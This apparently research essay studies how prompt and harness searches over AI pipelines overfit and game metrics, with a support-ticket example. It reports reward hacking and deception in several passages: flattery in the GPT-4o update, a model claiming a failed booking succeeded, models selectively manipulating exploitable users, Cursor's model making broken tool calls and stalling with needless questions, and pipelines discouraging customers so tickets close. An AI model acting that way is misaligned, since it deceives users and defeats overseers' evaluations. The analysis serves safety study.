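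Test results should show losses as well as gains. Promptimizer estimates how many mistakes each suggested prompt would fix and how many it would introduce. Jiang and colleagues tested a prompt that stopped their chatbot from asking needless questions, and found that the chatbot also skipped some necessary ones. Good changes outnumbered bad ones by about four to one, and the team left experts to decide whether the trade-off was acceptable.

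The reviewer also needs to know how much results vary by chance. When Jiang and colleagues made a meaningless edit to their diagnostic system, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in another, and only two of the changes appeared in both runs. At that rate, about three of the 52 held-out cases would change by chance, which makes their gain of five cases look modest.

For the third addition to the customer memory, the support lead might read: "This change stores the number of times each customer has reopened a ticket, and the router reads that number. The stated reason is to reduce repeat contacts. The change closes 12 more test tickets but fails on 2 that were closed before. It increases token use by 1 percent and adds no new tools." The company could hide the sentence about test tickets until the lead has written down a first opinion, so that the results don't influence it.

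## How much of the gain does a small search keep?

A support lead who reads every change can consider only a few candidates a month. A cap on prompt length rules out most designs, and REUSE gives the proposer almost no information about the evaluation set. Limits like these give up little of the gain if most of it comes from a few sensible changes, but if the gain keeps growing with the size of the search, a company that accepts them will fall behind companies that don't.

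The dispute is about a ratio. Let $S_0$ be the untuned pipeline's score on fresh tasks, and let $S_{\text{small}}$ and $S_{\text{large}}$ be the scores after a limited and an unlimited search. The share of the gain that the limited search keeps is

$$\kappa = \frac{S_{\text{small}} - S_0}{S_{\text{large}} - S_0}$$

If the large search raises the score by 10 points and $\kappa$ is 0.9, the limit costs one point.

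### A few prompts against a long search

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested how much of a prompt optimizer's gain comes from its more elaborate parts. The control is a bare loop:

1. Draw a few training examples at random.
2. Have a language model write a new prompt after reading them.
3. Score the prompt on a small fixed validation set.
4. Keep the prompt if it beats the best one so far.

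The model that writes the prompts is never given a failure record or an earlier winner. This setup is close to the frozen base proposed for quantilizers, which raised the worry that performance might drop a lot. Chen compared the loop with GEPA, which learns from earlier runs. The table gives test scores for pipelines built on GPT-4.1-mini. A rollout is one run of the pipeline or one call to the prompt writer.

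| Task | Untuned | Bare loop | GEPA | Rollouts, bare loop | Rollouts, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFBench) | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 620 | 3,593 |
| Verifying claims against documents (HoVer) | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 7,068 | 7,051 |
| Asking another model for help without leaking personal data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 920 | 2,426 |
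| Competition maths (AIME-2025) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 620 | 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 | 3,936 |

The averages tie because losses on two tasks cancel gains on three others. Each score comes from a single run, and Chen did not match the budgets. On HoVer, Chen first ran the bare loop for 620 rollouts, which scored 45.7, and then replaced that run with one as long as GEPA's. With the short run, the bare loop's average drops to 59.6 at about 690 rollouts per task, and $\kappa$ is 0.86 for about a sixth of GEPA's rollouts.

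Longer runs helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA, the bare loop reached 63.7, cutting the gap to GEPA from 6 points to 1.3. The same extension made no difference for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score. Chen attributes this to the added statistical pressure that each extra candidate puts on the validation set.

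The bare loop's prompts were also much shorter. Its PUPA prompt had 270 tokens, short enough for a support lead to check in a minute. GEPA's had 1,180, and much of it covered special cases that did not help on the test queries.

Other optimizers also level off early. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), a search designed for small budgets averaged 71.6 after 250 model calls and was no better after 1,000, while GEPA needed the full 1,000 to match it. In *SEPO* (2026), however, cutting the optimizer's search from several trajectories to one lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, to 56.4 percent.

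Short searches also lose part of their gain on fresh tasks. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) allowed at most three rounds of prompt revision. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set. The prompt search in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) wrote only seven candidates and scored them on 24 tasks. The agent's score rose by 20 points on those tasks and by 8 on 500 others. A gain of 8 points is good for seven candidates, but a team that looked only at its own 24 tasks would have expected 20.

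Mitra and Mahmud also counted which answers changed. On one set of 393 exam questions, the new prompts corrected 31 answers and made 23 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. In five of their nine configurations, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since rerunning an unchanged prompt also changes some answers. Still, a company that adopts a prompt because it closes eight more tickets should check how many tickets the old prompt closed that the new one doesn't. They used only one random seed and test sets of 30 to 66 questions.

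### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured how much a search has to learn from its evaluation set. Their agents, all instances of Claude Opus, developed recipes for training machine-learning models on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. One agent, the explorer, edited a training script, trained a model and requested its score on a validation set, repeating this for up to several hundred rounds.

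Each time the explorer set a new best score, another agent compressed its strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to match the score using only the message and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation set. It came within 5 percent of the explorer's score at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty message, it did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the matches depended on the messages. In a language-modelling run with about 30 unusual design choices, the result held up with a 16-token message but collapsed with an 8-token one.

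A short message limits overfitting because the new model depends on the validation set only through that message. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, each possible message leads to one model, which can be determined without the validation set. The finite-choice bound therefore applies, with the number of possible messages replacing the number of configurations.

A message of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 500 bits. That is too few to hold the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions, which take 5,000 bits, but plenty for "larger batches, different optimizer". The formal guarantee is still weak, allowing an error of 19 points with 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. It treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas the agents wrote in a dense shorthand drawn from far fewer possibilities.

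Bertran and colleagues also tested an explorer that learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, which is one bit per attempt. On all eight datasets it did as well as the explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better. If this carries over to pipelines, REUSE loses very little search performance by revealing only promotions. One-bit feedback also gives a tighter guarantee than the short messages do. By the same counting as in the Ladder, the guarantee is 4.7 points at the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, with 5,000 examples.

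They then tried to make compression fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation data, told them to maximize the validation score by any means, and on several tasks made memorizing easier with smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on untouched data. Fresh agents with 128-token messages failed to reproduce all 38 of these results and six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce therefore detected this deliberately provoked overfitting with 100 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity.

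The protection is much weaker for a support pipeline with 200 tickets. Five hundred bits are more than enough to record 200 outcomes, and the bound above comes to 95 points. A simple quirk takes very few bits to describe. The rule "If a message mentions an invoice, send the billing-outage notice" fits easily into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent given that rule would reproduce the whole 15-point gain on the old tickets.

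Ding and colleagues found a real shortcut of this size in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search-set questions, one option said that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and this was always the right answer. All three tuning systems they studied found this pattern. One encoded it as a line of code, one as a rule in a skill document and one as an instruction in a prompt. The held-out questions had the same pattern, and one tuned harness got all 53 of the held-out questions with that option right and 31 percent of the rest.

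Compression therefore detects a search that has memorized many details but can miss one that has found a single simple trick. Even strategies that fit into a sentence took the explorers up to several hundred rounds to find, so the experiment supports limits on feedback and design length more than limits on the number of rounds.

### Searching against trying again

Tuning uses a lot of computation, so a fair test has to compare it with using the same amount of computation without tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method got five attempts per task. Parallel sampling made five separate attempts with a fixed harness, while harness evolution tried five successive versions of the harness, each once on every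 task.

When the methods could use each task's unit tests, harness evolution averaged 69.7 percent and parallel sampling 82.0 percent, while a single try with the original harness scored 67.6 percent. The comparison favors parallel sampling, which used the unit tests to pick the best of its five tries and was then graded by the same tests. Its score is therefore the share of tasks that at least one try solved. The support company has no such tests for identifying which of five replies will fix a customer's problem. If harness evolution also gets credit for any success in five tries, it scores 79.0 percent, still below parallel sampling.

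Without the unit tests, the model had to judge its own attempts, and parallel sampling scored 72.3, harness evolution 67.4 and the single try 68.2. Wang and colleagues also split the tasks, tuning on 45, choosing a version on 10 and testing on the remaining 34. The tuned harness scored 63.2 on average, the same as the original.

The search covered only five versions, compared with about 60 in a typical Meta-Harness run, so the result is weak evidence about long searches. The accounting also makes sampling look better than it would be in a service that handles many tasks. A company pays for a tuned harness once, but making five tries instead of one would add about 8 cents to every support ticket, at the 10,000 tokens per ticket and \$2 per million tokens assumed earlier.

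Matched comparisons outside harness tuning have had mixed results. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), each method had \$20 to improve the best known bounds on nine mathematical problems. Plain random sampling did at least as well as the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling that built on earlier attempts did so on six. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares searches for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, giving each method ten runs of 64 proposals. The evolutionary searches were still improving at the end, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few draws.

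### Narrow spaces against wide ones

The smallest search the support company could run is to try existing harnesses and keep the best one. *How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model, though some harnesses suit some models better than others.

The study by Ding and colleagues contains a rough comparison of a narrow and a wide search space. SkillOpt, one of the study's three systems, edits only an instruction document, whereas Meta-Harness can rewrite the code. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes in both systems, and both tuned the same model on six tasks. The "remainder" columns show how much of each gain is left after removing detected shortcuts and the effect of extra computation, which is an upper limit on real improvement. CREATE, a test of creative association, has its own scoring unit, and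 the other rows are in percentage points.

| Task and tuned model | Gain, Meta-Harness | Remainder | Gain, SkillOpt | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld), Qwen3.5-4B | 60.0 | 4.2 | 46.2 | 25.9 |
| LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4 | 5.7 | 45.7 | 5.5 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench), Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench), Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
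| CREATE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | – |
| CREATE, Qwen3.6-35B | 7.5 | 0 | −0.3 (not significant) | – |

Meta-Harness had the larger total gain in every row, but its remainder was clearly larger in only three. One of those three gains did not carry over to held-out repairs, where the harness tuned for Qwen3.6-27B did worse than the original. On ALFWorld the code search mostly produced shortcuts, and the instruction search kept far more. The table is only tentative evidence of where a wide search space might help, because this was not a matched test of search spaces and the remainders come from the search set. The best candidate is software repair with a weak model, which is consistent with Shah and Kathrotia's results.

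Choosing the final version on a validation set raised the code searches' average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 16 Meta-Harness settings. RRSI's four accepted edits beat an unrestricted search on unseen benchmarks, which also suggests that some of what a wide search finds needs to be filtered out.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows which parts of one evolved harness produced its gain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, removing three tools that the search had invented lowered the held-out score by 0.090, and removing a file of lessons lowered it by 0.120. Most of the checks that enforced rules on the model made no measurable difference, but one that ran before the agent finished did. A search over prompts could have produced the lessons but not the tools.

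Letting the search also change its own improvement procedure adds less. When Yang and colleagues kept the editing agent in SelfSearch fixed, instead of letting each improved version edit the next, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 with DeepSeek V4, a difference of two to four of the 120 repair tasks. On this evidence, a company gives up very little by never letting its search rewrite its own procedure, and it avoids the widest and least predictable search space.

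### Long, unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence for larger searches comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Wang and colleagues chose it because they suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little to tune, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve at all. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions the agent uses with a human baseline. Each method had 2,000 actions per game on the 25 public games, and the versions of the harness differed in what the agent could change while it played.

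| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full set of changes improved the score by about 80 percent with both models. Changing only memory kept 47 percent of that gain with Claude and 28 percent with GPT. Because the budget stayed fixed while the space grew, this comparison is the closest yet to a direct measurement of $\kappa$ for a narrow space. The agents wrote tools, including one for comparing successive frames and one for marking routes. With these tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

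The agents had 12 hours each on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, including NetHack and a transport simulation. Letting them revise the harness raised the average score by 13.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5 percent with GPT-5.4, or about 11 percent overall. The fixed harness did slightly better in three of the ten pairings of game and model.

These agents tuned their harness to one game and were scored on that same game. Nobody tested whether the result transfers, which hardly matters for a game. A support pipeline that did the same would, like Live-SWE-agent, keep rewriting itself while in service. A company would therefore have to give up most of the limits on tuning in the setting where wide search helps most.

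The advantage may also shrink as models improve. Perfect scores on all 25 public games had already been reported for VISTA, the harness these experiments started from, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and only VISTA's own memory updates.

The studies suggest that a small search keeps roughly 80 percent or more of the gain on structured tasks with a clear output format and many earlier examples. It may keep less than half when an agent must work out an unfamiliar environment over many steps. HotpotQA falls in between because finding the right documents takes several steps, and the bare loop kept 79 percent of GEPA's gain there with a seventh of the rollouts. The company should probably expect the smaller loss, since support tickets are mostly familiar and repetitive, but its retriever also needs several steps to find the right documents. A small search does not guarantee a gain, and the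 improvement from Susnjak's prompt search was smaller than the spread between random seeds.

This reading is weakened by the fact that each study made the search small in a different way. Chen cut the number of rollouts and removed the reflection step, Bertran and colleagues cut the information flowing in and out, and Wang and colleagues changed what the agent could edit. The tasks also differed, so nobody can yet say whether long tasks benefit from wider search spaces, bigger budgets or both.

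### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would widen the search space step by step while holding the token budget fixed, including the tokens the proposer uses. Each search would use the same proposer and start from the same harness. The first would cover only numerical settings, and later ones would add prompts, then the wiring between modules, then arbitrary code, and finally the improvement procedure itself. A baseline would spend the same budget on repeated attempts with the original harness. Repeating all of this at a tenth of the budget and at ten times the budget would separate the effect of the space from the effect of the search's length.

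The tasks would have to be new to the proposer as well as to the search. Ding and colleagues kept several types of chore out of the ALFWorld search set, but the tuned harnesses still scored almost perfectly on them. The researchers think the proposer knew the benchmark from its training and wrote that knowledge into the code. Tasks written after the models' training cutoff would prevent this. Half should be structured, like support tickets, and half long and unfamiliar. The final test should use documents and layouts that differ from those in the search.

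Comparing a wide search with a narrow one would also take far more tasks and runs than any of the studies above used. Suppose the wide search gains 10 points and the narrow one 8, and the harnesses they produce get different results on 10 percent of tasks. Detecting that 2-point difference with 80 percent power takes about 2,000 fresh tasks, and Terminal-Bench has 89. Searches also vary from run to run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared evolutionary searches on a geometry problem and found that one method led when each had a single run and another led when each had forty. If the results of repeated searches have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 35 runs of each search.

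That is expensive, but a company can run a small version on its own tickets. It could give a prompt search and a code search the same budget, repeat each five times, and have staff judge the winners on tickets from the following month. Five runs of each would only detect a difference of about 5 points or more, but a smaller gain from code search may not be worth the extra review.

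## Frozen benchmarks or live outcomes?

The second dispute is whether selection may depend on how people react to the pipeline. A company can score candidate pipelines on a frozen benchmark, which is a fixed set of recorded tickets with a fixed way of grading the replies. Or it can send real customers to each candidate and keep the one that closes the most tickets. The search in the support-ticket example falls between the two, because it replays recorded tickets but lets simulated customers decide whether to reopen them.

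### The path through the customer

In live selection, a reply affects its own score through a person. The drafter writes the reply, the customer reads it and either writes back or doesn't, the ticket counts as open or closed after 24 hours, and the search keeps the version with more closed tickets. A reply can therefore score by solving the problem or by discouraging the customer from reporting that it remains. Write $x$ for the ticket, $a$ for the reply and $u$ for the customer's reaction. A frozen test computes $r = g(x, a)$, while a live one computes

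$$r = g(x, a, u), \qquad u \sim P(u \mid x, a)$$

Any candidate that shifts $P$ toward silence gets credit for it.

The reaction also affects which tickets arrive next. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, separates this effect from real improvement. Let $\mu(H, \pi)$ be the average score of version $H$ on a mix of tickets $\pi$. Customers send the mix $\pi_0$ to the incumbent $H_0$ and, once they have adjusted, the mix $\pi_1$ to the candidate $H_1$. With $S$ running over types of ticket, the live difference is

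$$\mu(H_1, \pi_1) - \mu(H_0, \pi_0) = \underbrace{\mu(H_1, \pi_0) - \mu(H_0, \pi_0)}_{\text{performance}} + \underbrace{\sum_S \big[\pi_1(S) - \pi_0(S)\big]\,\mu(H_1, S)}_{\text{composition}}$$

Suppose 30 percent of tickets are hard, and the incumbent closes 70 percent of simple tickets and 30 percent of hard ones, for an overall closure rate of 58 percent. A candidate closes the same share of each type, but its replies to hard questions are so tiresome that most customers with hard problems stop writing in. Hard tickets fall to 10 percent of the total, and the closure rate rises to 66 percent. The 8-point gain comes entirely from the change in the mix of tickets, so a frozen set would show no gain.

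A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real improvement. In Li's example, two models draft emails, and both succeed on 90 percent of routine requests, but one succeeds on 70 percent of difficult requests and the other on 30 percent. The better model's routine drafts are so good that most of its users move on to difficult requests. Over two turns it therefore succeeds 81.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for the weaker model, so a live test on that metric would favour the weaker one.

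### The case for a frozen benchmark

A frozen benchmark removes both routes because recorded customers can't respond to what the pipeline does. In a causal diagram of the kind Farquhar and colleagues used for MONA, no path would run from the pipeline's action through a person's later behaviour to the score. The search may still adopt a discouraging phrase by accident, but it won't systematically favour one unless the grader happens to score it higher.

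Frozen tests also need fewer tickets and are easier to audit, since a reviewer can rerun last month's comparison and check each ticket. If both versions answer the same tickets, about 2,000 are enough to detect a gain of 2 points, as calculated earlier. In a live test where each customer gets replies from only one version, detecting a rise from 60 to 62 percent takes about 9,300 customers per version. Testing 160 candidates that way would use about 1.5 million tickets, and customers would receive the replies of every bad candidate.

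Watching each customer for longer may not reduce the noise. Li shows in a simple linear model that if users and the system respond strongly enough to each other, early chance differences grow from turn to turn and the variance rises with the length of the test.

The frozen set keeps the weaknesses covered earlier. The search can overfit it through repeated use, and a reply can still exploit the grader.

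### The case for live outcomes

The strongest objection to frozen tests is that they stop resembling the work, since last year's tickets contain nothing about this year's product. Graders also become outdated. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on people's preferences up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5 percent of the time on that month's batch, but only 56 to 58 percent of the time on the next three batches (guessing would give 50 percent). Part of the drop is the usual loss on new data, because the model had trained on the September batch.

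Public benchmarks also leak into the training data of the models that write candidates, as Ding and colleagues suspected of ALFWorld. Recorded tickets can underrepresent the requests that the old pipeline handled badly, because customers stopped making them. If it handled refunds badly, for example, the tickets contain few refund requests, and a candidate that handles refunds well gains almost nothing on the frozen set. Li notes that a short live test can miss the gain as well, because users need time to discover that the system has improved.

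In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue for live signals, drawing on their work on Composer, the coding model of the code editor Cursor. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than a user. They turn users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

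Live tests also cover the parts of a product that a model benchmark omits. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests code as a developer types. In live tests, the new model alone raised the number of suggestions that each user dismissed by 12.24 percent, while the same model with a revised editor interface lowered it by 10.06 percent. Neither change is significant after correction for the 12 metrics in each experiment, but a benchmark of the model would have given both versions the same score.

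### What happened when systems learned from users' reactions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also saw cases where memory of past conversations made the flattery worse. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback.

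The case doesn't clearly favour frozen tests, because offline evaluations generally looked good too, and none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in the small live test also liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had reacted well. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the ratings.

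Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied the mechanism under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings of simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users rated the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A support pipeline is in the same position whenever it reports a fix that the customer can't check.

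In another setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Using a model judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

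Williams, Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and they acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training does when such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Since then, work with real users has found milder versions of the same problem. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) summarizes a 2025 system that learned from positive reactions in live traffic. The system reportedly produced a live gain, but there was also pressure to exploit the reward. The Meta team found models of thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and rarely give one for an early clarifying question.

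Cursor's model found two exploits. Its developers had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to make a broken call and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Jackson and colleagues think live users make such exploits harder to sustain, because real people object and their objections serve as bug reports. This holds only if the objections reach the system's developers. In the first exploit, the data pipeline discarded the evidence, and in the second, staff noticed a falling rate of edits. Developers who receive broken code usually complain, but when a support customer gives up, the ticket is closed and the problem can look solved.

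All of these systems changed a model's weights, which a harness search does not change. Wahi treats weight training, selection among samples and prompt optimization as three forms of the same feedback pressure, so a harness search should have an effect in the same direction, though perhaps not of the same strength. Choosing among eight candidates and the incumbent in each of 20 rounds gives the search at most 63 bits of information about live outcomes, far less than continuous training can absorb. But one sentence in a prompt is enough to discourage customers, and a proposer that also reads the live conversations gets much more than 63 bits.

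### Whether offline scores predict live results

If offline scores predicted live results well, a company could get most of the benefit of live selection without tuning on customers' responses. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft's team compared five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidates, and none of the correlations it showed was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because each correlation rests on only eight to ten experiments. With ten experiments, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant even without the correction.

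Frozen benchmarks and live tests each rejected candidates that the other would have passed. In the first phase, most rejected candidates failed because of faults such as duplicated code or misplaced insertions, and the team built a set of 19 tests to catch behaviours that the live averages missed. In the second phase, most failed in live use, because developers accepted fewer suggestions or kept less of the suggested code.

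*A/B Agent* (2026) gives a more favourable result. A language model rated proposed product changes before the live experiments, and its overall ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.67. A change that helped received a higher rating than one that hurt about 87 percent of the time. But rating a proposal is a different task from predicting how customers will respond to an agent over several messages.

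Li offers a way to check whether an offline ranking will hold. The live test must agree with it if the candidate's true offline lead is at least

$$\text{TV}(\pi_1, \pi_0) \times \big(\max_S \mu(H_1, S) - \min_S \mu(H_1, S)\big)$$

where TV is the share of tickets that move from one type to another. If the candidate closes 70 percent of simple tickets and 30 percent of hard ones, and 10 percent of tickets change type, a lead of 4 points is enough. If 20 percent change type, it takes 8 points. The company can estimate the shift from earlier releases, but it will underestimate it if its categories lump easy and hard tickets together.

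### Designs in between

Replay tests a new model on messages from real users, but it doesn't capture how they would react to the model's replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Where the real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better than forecasting no change when averaged over all categories.

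Its largest error was for a kind of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the large errors came from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently in the live product. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI also reports that rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were usually within a factor of 11 of the live rates, so outsiders can make rough estimates of live rates.

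Replay can't show whether a new reply solved the customer's problem, because the recorded customer never saw it. A grader has to judge the reply instead, and the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense after the first new reply. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system that uses live experiments to improve a recommender system, but adopts changes to its agents' instructions only by replaying the old and new versions offline, one agent at a time.

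Simulated customers can respond to new replies, but a candidate can again gain by persuading them, and they only spare real people during the search. They are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulators inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user, which is more than the 7 points the refund candidate gained in the support example.

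A third option is to use live traffic only to refresh the benchmark. The company adds new tickets each month, and staff grade the replies. Meta's team found that training on conversations with the latest version of its chatbot raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent compared with training on older ones. With a refreshed benchmark, the pipeline can still raise its score by changing the mix of tickets, though more slowly. If it has put customers off until hard tickets fall from 30 to 10 percent of the total, the new benchmark contains fewer of them, and a 15-point improvement on hard tickets raises the benchmark score by 1.5 points instead of 4.5. The company can prevent this by fixing the weight of each ticket type and by collecting problems from phone calls and from customers who left.

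The last option is a live veto, where the search maximizes an offline score and a limited live test can reject the winner but never choose it. A pipeline then gains no advantage in the search by making customers give up, as long as rejections are rare and the proposer isn't told the reason for them. If the team keeps searching until something passes, the live test becomes a selection signal, like the reserved grader discussed earlier.

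A veto based on ratings would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, so the live test should measure something a pleasing reply can't improve, such as whether the account works a week later. In response, OpenAI has committed to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when live metrics look good. It seems best for the support company, too, to let either live outcomes or staff judgement stop a candidate on its own.

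### Running one search on three signals

None of these studies ran the same harness search on different signals. A direct test would run one proposer in four arms, with the same starting pipeline, tools and budget in each. The first arm would select candidates using staff-graded replay, the second using simulated customers, and the third using live closure rates. The fourth would use staff-graded replay with a live veto. Each arm needs several repeats because searches vary from run to run.

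Researchers should then compare the winning pipelines on how they treat customers as well as on closure rates. They could plant failures that the customer can't see, like the failed booking, and count how often each pipeline reports success. They could also count replies that discourage reopening, check whether persistent complainers get different treatment, and contact the customers who stopped writing.

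Random samples would be a poor way to find targeted behaviour. If a pipeline misleads only 2 percent of customers, a reviewer must read 149 random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an example. Using test customers who show signs of being easy to mislead would reveal the behaviour sooner. The live arm puts real people at risk, so it should use volunteers who know about the experiment, even though they may complain more readily than ordinary customers.

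## Does selecting on outcomes produce goal-pursuing pipelines?

A pipeline that drives customers away with tiresome replies exploits its metric, but it need not be pursuing a goal across tasks. The customer memory is an invented example of goal-pursuing structure. The deepest disputed question about outer optimization is whether a real search would build anything like it. If it would, the company also needs to know which limits prevent that.

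### Why many scores favour open options

The most developed theoretical reason to expect such structure comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In it, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that decision rules which people can point at many targets tend to favour options that keep more outcomes reachable.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, he meets a ghost and dies. If he turns right, he survives and can reach a cherry or an apple. The table gives these three endings the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order and compares two ways of choosing.

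| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Taking the best ending | Drawing at random from the best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Dies half the time |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Dies half the time |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Dies half the time |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | Dies half the time |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | Survives |

Taking the best ending keeps Pac-Man alive in four of the six cases. The random draw, which is how a quantilizer or a satisficer might choose here, never makes death more likely than survival. Averaged over the six cases, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time under either rule, as he would if he picked one of the three endings uniformly at random. Softer selection doesn't remove this tendency, because he must stay alive to reach two of the three endings.

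The general result covers any two sets of outcomes, $A$ and a larger set $B$. Let $\theta$ be a list of values for all the outcomes, and let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in $X$. Suppose that every list favouring $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, and that no two lists share one. Then, counting over all rearrangements $\theta'$ of a list,

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}$$

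The proof matches each list that favours $A$ with $n$ lists that favour $B$, and no two lists that favour $A$ share a match. Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition holds for many rules when $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, just as the two fruits contain two copies of death. These rules include taking the best option, taking the best of $k$ random draws, satisficing, quantilizing from a uniform base, and even always picking the worst option.

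Suppose a month of customer support can end in 14 ways, and the pipeline must keep notes on customers to bring about 12 of them. Whatever 14 values we assign to the endings, at least six rearrangements of those values favour an ending that needs notes for every one that favours an ending that doesn't. The quantilizer's bound on harm doesn't prevent this, because it is relative to the base, and if the base is a uniform draw from the 14 endings, it already picks one that needs notes 86 percent of the time.

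### Whether a pipeline search fits the theorem

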